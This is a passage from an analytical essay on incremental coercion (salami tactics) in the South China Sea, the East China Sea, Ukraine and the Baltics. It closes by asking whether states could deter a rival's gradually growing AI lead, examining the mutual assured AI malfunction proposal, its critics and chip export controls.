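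Publicity more plausibly worked against the floating platform at Scarborough. SeaLight posted an image of a suspected structure on 2 June 2026, Manila protested formally on 9 June, and the platform was gone on 17 June. But China had called it temporary, and AMTI notes that it appeared as a Chinese survey ship was finishing an expedition to the shoal. The Maritime Executive's *Philippines Raise Alarm Over New Chinese Structures at Scarborough Shoal* (2026) counted eight buoys, antennas and other objects there since October 2025. Manila had publicised several of these too, and China left them in place. Publicity may have shortened the platform's stay, but there is no evidence yet that China had intended to keep it there.

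Publicity may also have helped to produce an agreement at Second Thomas Shoal. On 17 June 2024 Chinese crews rammed, boarded and punctured Philippine boats, and a Filipino sailor was badly hurt. Soon after Manila publicised the clash, the two governments reached a provisional arrangement for supplying the *Sierra Madre*. Pacific Forum's *Manila's Transparency Initiative* argues that publicity cannot deter provocations but can help make Beijing reconsider in particular situations. The injury may have mattered more than the publicity, because a death could have brought in the United States under its defence treaty with the Philippines. The arrangement has not ended the violence. CSIS's *Proving Ground* (2026) reports that Chinese coast guards injured another Filipino sailor at the shoal in July 2026.

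### Experiments and Chinese decisions

There is better evidence that publicity changes public opinion than that it changes a rival's conduct. Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos (2021), in *Private Eyes in the Sky*, used survey experiments to test how people respond to commercial satellite images. The images shifted public opinion and, depending on what they showed, strengthened or weakened the influence of a government's statements. An independent group such as AMTI can therefore help a truthful government and embarrass an untruthful one. But the experiments measured the opinions of survey respondents, and a rival's orders to its coast guard are much harder to change.

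Zhang (2019) used official documents, interviews and incident data to study when China coerced its neighbours in the South China Sea between 1990 and 2015. In her theory, China uses coercion when it has a strong need to look resolute and the economic cost is low. She measures that need partly by how much international news agencies cover a challenge to China, because other governments may be watching how it reacts. When China also fears that its neighbours will unite against it, she expects it to choose sanctions or coast guard ships over the navy.

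Publicity could therefore have two opposite effects. Video of a small Philippine boat defying a Chinese cutter may give Beijing a reason to respond, while the foreign support that the video attracts gives it a reason to keep the response non-military. Neither study tests the Philippine campaign. Zhang's data end eight years before it, and she measures coverage of challenges to China, not coverage of China's own misconduct.

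### American disclosures before the invasion of Ukraine

The United States tried exposure on a much larger scale before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, publishing secret intelligence about what Russia was about to do. Officials called this "prebuttal". *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a study for the US Army War College, reconstructs the sequence of events.

| Date | What American officials disclosed |
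|---|---|
| 3 December 2021 | Plans for an offensive with up to 175,000 troops, reported in *The Washington Post* |
| 14 January 2022 | Russian operatives in place to stage a fake attack on Russia's own side |
| 20 January | Russian recruitment of Ukrainian officials to take over the government |
| 28 January | Field hospitals and blood supplies near the border |
| 3 February | A plan for a fake video of a massacre, with corpses and actors as mourners |
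| 11 February | A warning that the invasion could begin "any day now" |
| 16 February | Evidence that Russian troops were not withdrawing, as Moscow claimed |

Some NATO governments had doubted the warnings, partly because Washington would not reveal its sources. Commercial satellite images let outsiders check the Russian build-up themselves. The images could not show whether Putin meant to use the troops or was only bargaining, just as a photograph of a buoy cannot show whether the state that placed it will later build an island there.

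The disclosures did not prevent the invasion. The Independent quoted a Ukrainian official as saying, "We wish it were a deterrence victory, not an intelligence victory". President Volodymyr Zelensky had feared that public warnings would cause panic and damage the economy.

Jones argues that the disclosures delayed the attack by spreading distrust in Moscow and forcing Russia to change its plans. The evidence for a delay is weak. American intelligence had pointed to an attack on 16 or 17 February and Russia attacked on the 24th, but the gap could also mean that the forecast was wrong.

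The disclosures more plausibly influenced allies. Several governments agreed on sanctions days before the invasion, and NATO members increased their arms deliveries within two days of it. INSS's *Intelligence and the War in Ukraine* (2022), an Israeli assessment, credits the disclosures with helping to form a broad Western front, although they failed to deter Russia. The West reacted faster than it had over Crimea, but an open attack on Kyiv would probably have brought a stronger reaction even without the disclosures.

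RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal*, written as the invasion began, accepts that disclosing intelligence countered Russian disinformation but argues that leaks alone can never deter a leader. Each disclosure also shows the other side what American spies have been watching, so it can protect that information better. The Philippine videos do not have this drawback, because a Chinese captain already knows that the Filipinos alongside have cameras.

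### Objections and replies

One objection is that publicity makes compromise harder, because neither side wants to back down in front of an audience. Zhang's theory gives this some support. Ibarra and Arugay agree that tension has risen but oppose trading silence for concessions, arguing that Philippine leaders might make improper promises in private, or that China might claim promises that were never made. The disputed 2012 withdrawal from Scarborough, which rested on a spoken understanding, illustrates the risk. Discretion has not obviously worked better. Misalucha-Willoughby (2024), in *Navigating Turbulence at Second Thomas Shoal*, found that neither Duterte's friendlier policy nor Marcos's transparency was changing China's behaviour.

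Audiences may also lose interest. According to The Diplomat, the Philippine campaign had reached its "saturation point" by September 2024, since China had shown that it could absorb the damage to its reputation. American officials similarly risked "crying wolf" before the invasion of Ukraine, and Jones says they stopped naming dates for an attack after one passed without it. Powell wants to recruit more countries. In Atienza's *Philippines may attract more security deals with its transparency campaign*, he says that China can hope to defeat the method by intimidating the Philippines as long as the Philippines is largely alone in using it. But other governments may not want to join. Powell told the Senate that Taiwan's government had kept quiet about 12 Chinese oil and gas rigs near Pratas Island until independent researchers exposed them.

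China also fights back with its own publicity. In *Beijing's Disinformation Campaign Against West Philippine Sea Transparency*, Powell (2025) accuses China of a coordinated effort to discredit SeaLight. As a former American officer, Powell is an easy target for the charge that Washington is behind the transparency campaign. In *Padilla, Tarriela trade fresh barbs over WPS messaging*, Apacible (2026) reports that an AI-generated video from Chinese state media set off a public quarrel in July 2026 between Tarriela and a Philippine senator, Robin Padilla.

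The most troubling objection is that the videos publicize Philippine weakness. A film of Chinese ships driving off a Philippine boat with water cannon shows misconduct, but it also shows that China controls the water. Ordaniel replies that silence would look like consent, and that allies would have little reason to speak up for a country that did not complain. This is convincing as a legal and diplomatic argument, but it does not help the crew of the Philippine boat.

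Powell and Goirigolzarri accept that exposure alone is not enough to defeat a determined opponent. In September 2024, after five months of publicised harassment, the coast guard ship *Teresa Magbanua* left Sabina Shoal, in the Spratlys, because Chinese ships had blocked its supplies and its crew were ill. The publicity campaign had won Manila offers of American help to supply the *Sierra Madre*, but Manila had by then declined several of them, partly to show that it could defend its own waters. Accepting help at sea would have raised the risk of the wider clash that both allies wanted to avoid.

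## Which counter-strategies have worked

The Philippines has held Second Thomas Shoal since 1999 with a few marines on a rusting wreck, but it could not keep its coast guard ship *Teresa Magbanua* at Sabina Shoal through publicity. A defender can succeed in four ways. It *prevents* a step if the rival never takes it, *halts* it if the rival starts but does not finish, and *reverses* it if the rival gives back what it took. It *slows* a step if the rival still takes it, but later or at greater expense or risk.

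| Method | Best result | Clearest failure |
|---|---|---|
| Presence and blocking | Halted China's road at the original Doklam site, 2017 | Scarborough Shoal, 2012, where China sent more ships |
| Tripwires | Probably prevented the seizure of Second Thomas Shoal | South Korea, 1950 |
| Counter-seizure | Reversed China's advance at Pangong Tso, 2021, after India took the Kailash heights | Left Depsang and Demchok blocked until 2024 |
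| Sanctions | The threat of them probably helped to slow commercial hacking, 2015 | Crimea, 2014 |
| Explicit commitments | May have prevented a landing on the Senkaku Islands and an artificial island at Scarborough | American demands to stop building in the Spratlys, 2015 |
| Law | The 2016 award denied China a legal right to the waters around Mischief Reef | China kept the reef |
| Exposure | May have hastened the removal of a floating platform at Scarborough, 2026 | Antelope Reef, from 2025 |

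### Nine incidents at sea

*Countering Coercion in Maritime Asia* (Green, Hicks and colleagues, 2017), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), is the most systematic comparison of such methods. It reconstructs nine incidents involving China, chosen to differ in date, participants, subject and outcome. It classifies each by whether China was contesting the existing situation or exploiting a position it already had, and by whether physical control or a rule was at stake.

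| Incident | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment of the US ship *Impeccable*, 2009 | Contesting a rule | The ship came back with an escort |
| Trawler collision near the Senkakus, 2010 | Contesting control | Japan kept the islands |
| Scarborough Shoal, 2012 | Contesting control | China took the shoal |
| Japan's nationalisation of three Senkaku islands, 2012 | Contesting control | Japan kept the islands |
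| Air defence zone over the East China Sea, 2013 | Exploiting a rule | China kept the zone but did not act against aircraft that ignored it |
| Island-building in the Spratlys, from 2013 | Exploiting control | China built the islands |
| Second Thomas Shoal, 2014 | Contesting control | The Philippines supplied its garrison |
| Oil rig near the Paracels, 2014 | Exploiting control | China withdrew the rig early |
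| Dangerous interception of a US aircraft, 2014 | Contesting a rule | American flights continued |

The United States did best when it was protecting its own ships and aircraft. The *Impeccable*, an unarmed surveillance ship, withdrew after Chinese vessels harassed it in China's exclusive economic zone. It returned within days with a destroyer, and China ended the confrontation. No ally was involved, so Washington did not have to worry about what a partner might do.

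Vietnam had a harder task in 2014, when China placed an oil rig in disputed waters. Vietnam sent dozens of paramilitary vessels against a stronger Chinese fleet and kept them there for weeks. Green and colleagues argue that this willingness to take risks persuaded China to remove the rig ahead of schedule, but China said the rig had finished its work. Rigs are also designed to move, so Beijing gave up much less by withdrawing this one than it would have by giving up an artificial island.

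In the Spratlys, by contrast, President Barack Obama called on China throughout 2015 to stop dredging, but his government neither obstructed the work nor threatened a penalty. The CSIS study argues that these demands only drew attention to the failure to enforce them. It recommends that leaders draw only red lines they are willing to enforce, and accept more risk in enforcing them.

It also criticises agreements meant to make encounters safer. The American and Chinese navies and air forces adopted rules for unplanned meetings, but China refused similar rules for coast guards, where it has the advantage. The agreements therefore reduced the risk of accidents where the United States was stronger, but left China free to use its coast guard for risky encounters.

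The study's advice to be clear and firm is sensible, but its evidence is partly circular, because firmness is easier to recognise after it has worked. According to AMTI, Washington reaffirmed its alliance with Manila during the Scarborough standoff. If the Chinese ships had then left, that statement might now look like a well-judged warning.

### The promise to defend the Senkakus

The Senkakus are uninhabited islands in the East China Sea that Japan administers and China claims as the Diaoyu. In 2012 the Japanese government bought three of them, and China responded by stepping up its challenge to Japanese control. Japan and the United States had misunderstood each other about the purchase, which made the crisis harder to manage.

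In April 2014 Obama said publicly that Article V of the US–Japan security treaty applied to the Senkaku Islands. The article commits the United States to act if someone attacks territory under Japan's administration. Green and colleagues think tensions stabilised after this statement, and they cite the episode in arguing for clear commitments.

China has not landed troops on the Senkaku Islands, and Obama's 2014 promise that the US defense treaty with Japan covers them may have prevented a seizure. But Chinese government ships continued to patrol nearby, almost every day by the early 2020s. The promise did little to stop them because a coast guard ship sailing past an island is not obviously an armed attack. The patrols might even weaken the promise over time. The treaty covers only territory that Japan administers, and China can point to its own regular policing as evidence that Japan no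 longer administers the islands alone.

The effect of the promise is also hard to separate from that of Japan's own strength. Japan has a large coast guard and a capable navy, and hosts major American bases. The Philippines had none of these in 2012, when China took Scarborough.

Altman considers the lack of a Japanese garrison on the Senkakus a serious weakness. He accepts that sending one would be risky, but thinks it will become harder as China grows stronger. If China did seize the largest island, he suggests that Japan could occupy the smaller ones instead of attacking or merely protesting. Like India's move onto the Kailash heights, this would give Japan something to bargain with, although the smaller islands may not be worth much to China if it already holds the largest.

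### A garrison on a wreck

The Philippines keeps a garrison of marines on the *Sierra Madre* at Second Thomas Shoal, near China's base at Mischief Reef. By 2013 Chinese vessels were keeping a constant watch nearby. When the vessels turned back a supply mission in March 2014, Manila and Washington had already had nearly a year to prepare for a blockade. Green and colleagues attribute the success of the next mission to this joint planning.

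China has far more force in the area than it needs to capture the ship, but it would have to attack Filipino marines. That could bring in the United States, which has said openly since 2019 that its defence treaty covers attacks on Philippine forces in the South China Sea. China has instead obstructed the garrison's supplies. It objects especially to building materials, which could stop the wreck from falling apart.

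This method led to the clash of June 2024, in which a Filipino sailor was badly hurt. The two governments reached their provisional understanding on supply missions that July but immediately disagreed about its terms. Beijing said supplies could pass after advance notice and an on-site inspection, but Manila denied agreeing to either. Missions resumed that month, and the arrangement reduced the immediate danger without settling who had the right to control access.

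The violence has continued into 2026, but the Philippine garrison on the grounded ship at Second Thomas Shoal has done better than the Philippine ships at Scarborough Shoal. Those ships left because of a typhoon, and the Chinese were still there afterwards. A grounded ship cannot sail away in bad weather or under a disputed agreement. But the garrison still depends on supplies, and China can keep testing how much force it can use against the supply boats.

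### The dispute over tripwires

The *Sierra Madre*'s garrison works much like the one in West Berlin, the usual model for a tripwire. Soviet-controlled territory surrounded the city, where the Western powers kept up to 12,000 troops, about 7,000 of them American. Thomas Schelling asked what so few could do against the Red Army and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." He thought their deaths would make it impossible for Washington to stay out of a war. Altman cites West Berlin as a precedent when he recommends tripwires against faits accomplis.

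Reiter and Poast (2021), in *The Truth About Tripwires*, reply that there was probably no attack to deter. Archives opened since Schelling wrote indicate that neither Stalin in 1948 nor Nikita Khrushchev in the 1950s and early 1960s intended to invade West Berlin. East German and Soviet leaders discussed the flight of East Germans to the West and the possibility of closing access to the city, but not capturing it, even as a contingency.

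This evidence weakens the claim that the garrison stopped a planned invasion, but it doesn't rule out that the garrison made invasion so unattractive that nobody planned one. The Soviet Union did block the land routes to the city in 1948, and East Germany closed the border in 1961. Both moves put pressure on the West without attacking its troops.

Reiter and Poast also doubt that the deaths of a few soldiers reliably bring a larger response from the country that sent them. In October 1941 German submarines attacked two American destroyers and killed 126 people, but President Franklin Roosevelt ordered no retaliation. After American peacekeepers died in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993, the United States eventually withdrew. Even if the country that sent the soldiers wants to respond, an attacker may hope to win before help arrives.

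Their best evidence comes from Korea. When Kim Il Sung asked Stalin in March 1949 to support an invasion of the South, Stalin first asked how many American troops were there. Kim said as many as 20,000, alongside a South Korean army of about 60,000, and Stalin refused. By September, North Korea estimated that between 500 and 2,400 American troops remained. Stalin approved an invasion in April 1950, telling Kim that "the war should be quick and speedy".

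Other things changed besides the number of American troops. During 1949 the Communists won the civil war in China and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. Reiter and Poast say the evidence does not prove that the withdrawal caused the invasion. But Stalin's questions show that he cared how well the Americans could fight, and the few hundred who remained did not deter him. The United States intervened anyway, so its eventual willingness to fight was not enough to prevent the war.

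Survey experiments have tested the link between tripwires and public opinion more directly. Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward described one in a 2018 article on Good Authority, a political science website. They showed each of 1,200 online participants five pairs of imaginary crises in which one country attacked another. They randomly varied 15 details, including how many American troops were in the victim's country, and measured support for intervention.

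| Detail of the crisis | Change in support for intervention |
|---|---|
| A few thousand US troops present, compared with none | About +3 percentage points |
| Tens of thousands present, compared with none | About +3 |
| An alliance treaty with the victim | About +5 |
| Roughly even odds of success, compared with near certainty | About −6 |
| Probable failure, compared with near-certain success | About −15 |
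| More than 10,000 US casualties expected, compared with several hundred | About −17 |

In one experiment, a small force raised support about as much as a large one, but neither raised it much. The prospect of defeat or heavy losses had a far greater effect. The experiment did not test how support changes when the troops die, because the attacker had not struck them directly. Musgrave and Ward tested this in two further experiments, reported in *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021). Imagined attacks on deployed troops raised support for escalation only modestly, and the pattern fitted a wish for revenge better than concern for America's reputation.

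People may react differently to real deaths than to deaths described in a survey, and a president can respond without waiting for public pressure. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, argues that because of nationalism, even a small force commits the country that sent it. But the surveys cast doubt on Schelling's assumption that the troops' deaths would force their government to respond.

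This dispute mostly concerns large attacks, in which the aggressor is already prepared to kill. A small garrison can be more useful against salami tactics, because it rules out a quiet seizure. A state can land people on an empty reef at night and claim they are fishing, but to take an occupied reef it has to attack the defenders or starve them out. It then loses much of the benefit of acting in small steps, whether or not the garrison's deaths would lead to a wider war.

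### NATO's battlegroups

NATO's deployments near Russia have to deter both kinds of attack. In 2016 the alliance decided to send a multinational battalion, called a battlegroup, to each of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland. A RAND war game that year found that Russian forces could reach the outskirts of Riga and Tallinn in about 60 hours. Reiter and Poast concluded that the battlegroups in the Baltic states were too small and poorly equipped to prevent this. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, NATO agreed to enlarge the battlegroups to brigades where necessary, and Germany began stationing a full brigade in Lithuania.

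Russia has not seized any land from these four countries, but it had not done so before the battlegroups arrived either, and attacking a NATO member would be dangerous even without them. The battlegroups' effect on the risk of a small land grab is therefore uncertain, though they make it harder to take a town without meeting foreign troops.

Infantry battalions have not prevented smaller intrusions. An article from the Center for European Policy Analysis lists a Russian helicopter's violation of Estonian airspace in 2022 and a 2023 Russian strike on a Ukrainian port that broke windows in a Romanian village across the Danube. Battalions are poorly suited to stopping either. The author warns that treating such breaches as normal will make more serious ones easier, and proposes that NATO members respond with small steps of their own.

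Lithuania had tried something like this in 2022 by restricting the transit of sanctioned goods to Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Lithuania and Poland, but it backed down under pressure. The author thinks the restrictions were right and wants Lithuania to revisit them, but allies may reasonably have feared that Russia would respond with a larger step. A country that depends on allies for its defence cannot easily decide alone how much risk to take.

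### Stopping a step before it is complete

Maass therefore puts less weight on threats of war. In *Salami Tactics* he recommends watching vulnerable places closely, fortifying the most important points and giving defenders time to react before an intruder has secured control.

A fast response can matter as much as a strong one. In *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis*, which draws on Altman's data, US Army officer Colas (2022) finds that a vigorous military response while a seizure is under way is often enough to make it fail. This is consistent with Crimea, where Ukraine had about a week before Russian reinforcements made a counterattack much harder.

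If denial fails, Maass suggests penalties such as sanctions, cyber operations and a fait accompli against some other interest of the attacker. Green and colleagues add that penalties are more believable when they relate to the offence. Beijing would be more likely to believe a threat to sanction companies that dredge reefs than a threat to tax all Chinese exports.

Maass acknowledges a difficulty with his own advice. Attackers usually choose places that matter little to the defender or its ally, so neither wants to spend resources protecting them. In the earlier example of twenty islets worth 5 each, suppose that guarding an islet costs 2 and always works. Guarding all twenty costs 40, as much as losing eight. If the rival will take only three, leaving all twenty unguarded loses the defender 15, which is 25 less than guarding them would cost. If the rival will take twelve, the defender would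 lose 60, so guarding them all saves 20.

The right choice depends on how far the rival will go, which the defender usually doesn't know. If the defender guards only a few of the islets, the rival may go to the others instead. But the defender may not need to guard them all permanently if it can see a landing coming and reach the islet in time. This is why Maass emphasises surveillance and rapid response.

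### The missing successes

It is hard to know how often any of these methods prevents a small step, because a rival that decides not to act seldom leaves a record. All nine incidents in the CSIS study had already begun, so the study omits cases in which a method deterred the first step. A method that failed once in a hundred attempts would appear in such a collection only as a failure.

Colas notes that most land grabs since 1990 have occurred where there was no garrison. Garrisons may deter attackers, but governments also tend to put troops in places they value and would fight for anyway. A missing garrison may therefore be more a sign of the government's low interest in a place than the cause of its seizure, so comparing guarded places with unguarded ones does not fully show whether garrisons prevent seizures.

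In *Being There*, Gartzke and Kagotani (2017) use data from after the Second World War to study attacks and threats against American allies. They find that deterrence fails less often when a larger share of American military power is on an ally's territory, and more often when a larger share is nearby but outside it. This may be because nearby ships and aircraft can leave as easily as they can help. But the United States does not choose its bases at random, and the study's measure does not distinguish small tripwire forces from forces large enough to change the result of a battle.

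This uncertainty also affects the case for accepting some losses. A government that defends every reef may spend more than the reefs are worth, or fight a war it could have avoided. If it promises to defend them all and then does not, its other promises become less believable. Green and colleagues suggest that when Washington will not risk stopping a move, it should avoid threats and strengthen its alliances instead, so that the move still sets China back in the long term.

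However, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that countries that had yielded territory were much more likely to face new territorial challenges. Maass also warns that small gains can lead to much larger ambitions. The United States first wanted to trade freely on the Mississippi, then wanted New Orleans to protect that trade, and went on to annex Florida. He advises governments to identify the point at which a series of losses might begin to threaten something vital, and to resist before reaching it.

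The United States seems to have drawn a line at Scarborough Shoal, where it has tolerated Chinese patrols but apparently warned China against building an island. Filipino fishermen who used to work in the lagoon have suffered much of the harm from that choice.

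## Whether an AI lead could grow in steps too small to answer

At Scarborough Shoal, the United States could warn China against building an artificial island, a definite act that everyone would notice. A government that fears a rival's progress in artificial intelligence would find it harder to say what it forbids, because each new model is usually only somewhat better than the last.

In March 2025 three Americans proposed a way to deter a bid for dominance in AI. They were Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They feared that a state with sole control of *superintelligence*, AI far better than people at nearly everything, could gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that no rival could effectively resist. They expected rivals to foresee this and threaten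 to disable any project that came too close, through anything from covert interference to open attack. They called the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

The name is slightly misleading, because the proposal relies mainly on deterrence by denial, the threat to stop a project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack.

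### No equivalent of a missile launch

The best-known objection is in Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, published that April. A state can tolerate a rival's nuclear missiles and respond only if the rival launches one. AI development has no event as clear as a launch, which creates what they call a "salami slicing problem". If the United States approached superintelligence gradually, China would have to choose a step at which to risk war, though that step would look much like the one before it. Most people also regard training an AI model as ordinary business, so China would seem to be the aggressor if it acted.

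In a later essay, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney describes how the slicing might work. The United States could slowly add computing capacity and run larger training projects without ever making a jump that prompted China to intervene.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis's essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raises the same problem and adds that a limit is useful only if the other side can monitor it. A model that is better at programming will probably also be better at AI research, even if nobody built it for that. Developers often can't predict what a new model will be able to do, and foreign governments know even less. Developers can also improve a model considerably after training. The proposal's supporters hope that threats would get inspectors into rival projects. Abecassis calls this circular, because the threat depends on a limit that the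 state making it could monitor only if its inspectors already had access.

Spies can count chips and data centres, but Arnold (2025) warns in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that these may be poor guides to progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost much less to develop than leading American ones, partly because of better algorithms. The release surprised senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations. A government could also overestimate a rival's progress, for example by assuming that chips stockpiled for a national cloud service were meant for a secret project.

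### A line at automated research

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to these critics in September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They said that the proposal does contain a usable limit, *intelligence recursion*, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems build their successors. They argued that a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation would be recognisable, and cited projections that recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act.

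Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a limit need not be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has brought down the power grid. They concede that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is too vague a threshold to work. If verbal warnings failed, they say, an early, limited act of sabotage would show the rival that it had crossed a line.

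The power grid is a weaker example than it looks. A blackout is conspicuous, so the only uncertainty is how bad it must be to provoke a response. Vague threats may have prevented a blackout, but they have not stopped smaller intrusions into American infrastructure that could prepare for one. Delaney also argues that Russia would probably be bolder if it were sure of getting away with its incursions, even though no NATO country has said exactly which one would lead it to shoot down an aircraft. This is persuasive, but the incursions continue, so an imprecise limit can keep each step small without ending the series.

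The threshold for recursion has the same weakness. If AI systems did 95 per cent of the research at a laboratory and a few people approved the experiments, the laboratory could say its research was not fully autonomous, much as Schelling's child could say he was not yet "in" the water.

### Where the two sides differ

The critics disagree about how AI will advance. Mazarr, the RAND analyst who had earlier defended the idea of the gray zone, writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that he expects superintelligence to arrive through "a thousand incremental steps", with faster gains in some fields than in others. He finds this mostly reassuring, because no single step would let one country dominate the rest. Abecassis worries that the approach to recursion would be smooth and that recursion itself might then move too fast for anyone to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument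 depends on a change abrupt enough to recognise but slow enough to interrupt.

They also disagree about whether the threat would work. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) point out in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state which gives in to the threat loses its project, just as it would if a rival disabled it. It may therefore carry on and hope the project survives. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still push developers towards less alarming methods and make them spend money on protection. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, sabotage slowed AI development but never halted it, though he admits the sample is small.

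Both sides accept that a superintelligent rival would be frightening. They disagree mainly about whether a government could recognise the danger while it still had an effective response that it was willing to use. Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he thinks it 60 per cent likely that it would delay American development by at least six months, and if it did, 60 per cent likely that the United States would back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 per cent. These are one person's guesses, but the result is high for someone who helped to write the best-known objection.

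### What one data centre is worth

Maass's model, in which a defender responds only when it expects to prevent greater losses than the response would cause, helps to show what the disagreement depends on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival's new data centre would cause a government a loss of 1 in influence, while falling permanently under the rival's power would cause it a loss of 1,000. Disabling the data centre would cause a loss of 100, mostly through the risk of war, and would have an even chance of preventing the other two losses.

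If the government considers only the data centre, sabotage saves an expected 0.5 at a cost of 100, so the government does nothing. It should act once it sees more than about a 20 per cent chance that this data centre will lead to the larger loss. If sabotage has only a 10 per cent chance of success, it should act only when that loss is almost certain. Doubts about whether sabotage would work therefore matter as much as doubts about red lines.

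The 20 per cent threshold still applies when an advance is gradual, but it is harder to notice when it is crossed. Each new data centre raises the estimate slightly, and officials can always wait for better information. Clear evidence of recursion would raise the estimate all at once, which is the best argument for setting the limit at that point.

However, the evidence is unlikely to be clear. Suppose that one in twenty suspicious projects is a recursion, and that intelligence agencies recognise nine-tenths of those but also raise the alarm over a tenth of the harmless ones. Only about a third of their alarms would be correct. Using the numbers above, those odds would still justify an attack if every recursion led to the larger loss, even though about two in three attacks would hit harmless projects.

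Other researchers doubt that many governments would take the risk. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that seems harmless. They make an exception for a rival whose AI is evidently improving itself very quickly.

Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* presents a framework for judging when the race might lead to war. A RAND paper on the same framework, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, concludes that the probability is low. But it rates an attack to preserve a monopoly on human-level AI as more likely than an attack to prevent one, so the leading country may be more dangerous than its rival.

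### The gap between American and Chinese models

Published measurements show an American lead in AI, but nothing close to a monopoly. The research group Epoch AI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute express the gap in months. The British estimate, reported in The Decoder, is for open models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese. Others use percentages, including Stanford University's AI Index (reported by Business Today, 2026) and Bloomberg Intelligence (reported in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, gives a later figure.

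| Measure | Period | Chinese or open models' lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI, for DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| AI Security Institute, in The Decoder | 2026 | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 in early 2025 |
| Stanford, in Business Today | March 2026 | 2.7 per cent |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* | June 2026 | 6 per cent, down from 9 per cent in May |
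| China Daily | October 2026 | About 3 per cent |

Stanford's report says the gap has "effectively closed" and that the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025, but Epoch AI finds that every leading model since 2023 has been American. The choice of tests can explain some of this disagreement, since a model may lead on one and trail on another. A small percentage difference in scores can also correspond to a lag of several months if the best models all score close to the maximum.

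A lag measured in months may understate a growing danger. A comment beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article, defending the proposal, argues that security depends on the difference in abilities, and that a short delay could mean a huge difference if progress accelerated. Epoch AI found that since September 2024 its index of the best models' abilities has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for models without the newer "reasoning" methods. By a rough calculation, a seven-month lag equals 3.5 points at the slower rate and about 8 at the faster one. If automated research multiplied the faster rate by ten, the same lag would equal more than 80 points, though nobody knows how many points amount to a decisive strategic advantage.

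The index has risen in nearly a straight line, as one would expect from Wildeford and Delaney's objection. A government watching it would have found no month that obviously called for a response. CAISI's comparison also covers only released models, whereas a recursion would probably begin with models that a company had not yet released.

AI already does some of the work of improving AI. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that the early stages of a self-reinforcing cycle had arguably begun, because coding agents were now crucial to AI engineering. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish such AI-assisted research from recursion. The distinction is reasonable, but laboratories are approaching the line between the two by using more and more AI assistance, as Abecassis predicted. It is unclear what outsiders would see when a laboratory reached that line.

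### How governments have responded so far

Governments have mostly answered individual Chinese models by testing them. After DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July and judged it probably the most capable open model at its release, though still behind the leading American models. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American government institutes, found the model much less capable at cyberattacks than the latest leading models. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model.

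These mild responses suit a gap of a few months. China has not behaved as if it faced an emergency either. According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts see no approaching moment of profound strategic disadvantage, and regard the spread and use of AI as equally important. Low fear of further losses would explain this calm, but so would a dangerous lead that was growing without anyone noticing.

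Some RAND analysts would rather make a rival's lead less dangerous than try to identify the step that creates it. Mazarr proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States keep up technically and protect its infrastructure and computer networks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience. In Maass's terms, this approach reduces the further losses a state has to fear. It would help little if superintelligence could overcome any defence, which Hendrycks and Khoja think is possible.

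### Chip export controls

The strongest response so far has been to restrict chip supply. The United States began limiting sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. Abecassis mentions export controls as the only existing measure like the threats and sabotage in the proposal.

Such controls suit a gradual competition because they apply whether or not a particular project looks alarming, so officials don't have to decide which model is dangerous. Officials can also count chips more easily than they can judge algorithms. Abecassis suggests setting international limits at the same early stage, on the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. He accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of AI.

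The evidence on whether the controls work is mixed. While they were in force, the gap measured by Bloomberg Intelligence narrowed from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year to 6 per cent in June 2026, as Chinese companies found ways to use less computing power. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the controls and a crackdown on copying could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. That lag would still be within the range Epoch AI has measured since 2023. None of these figures shows how large the gap would have been without controls.

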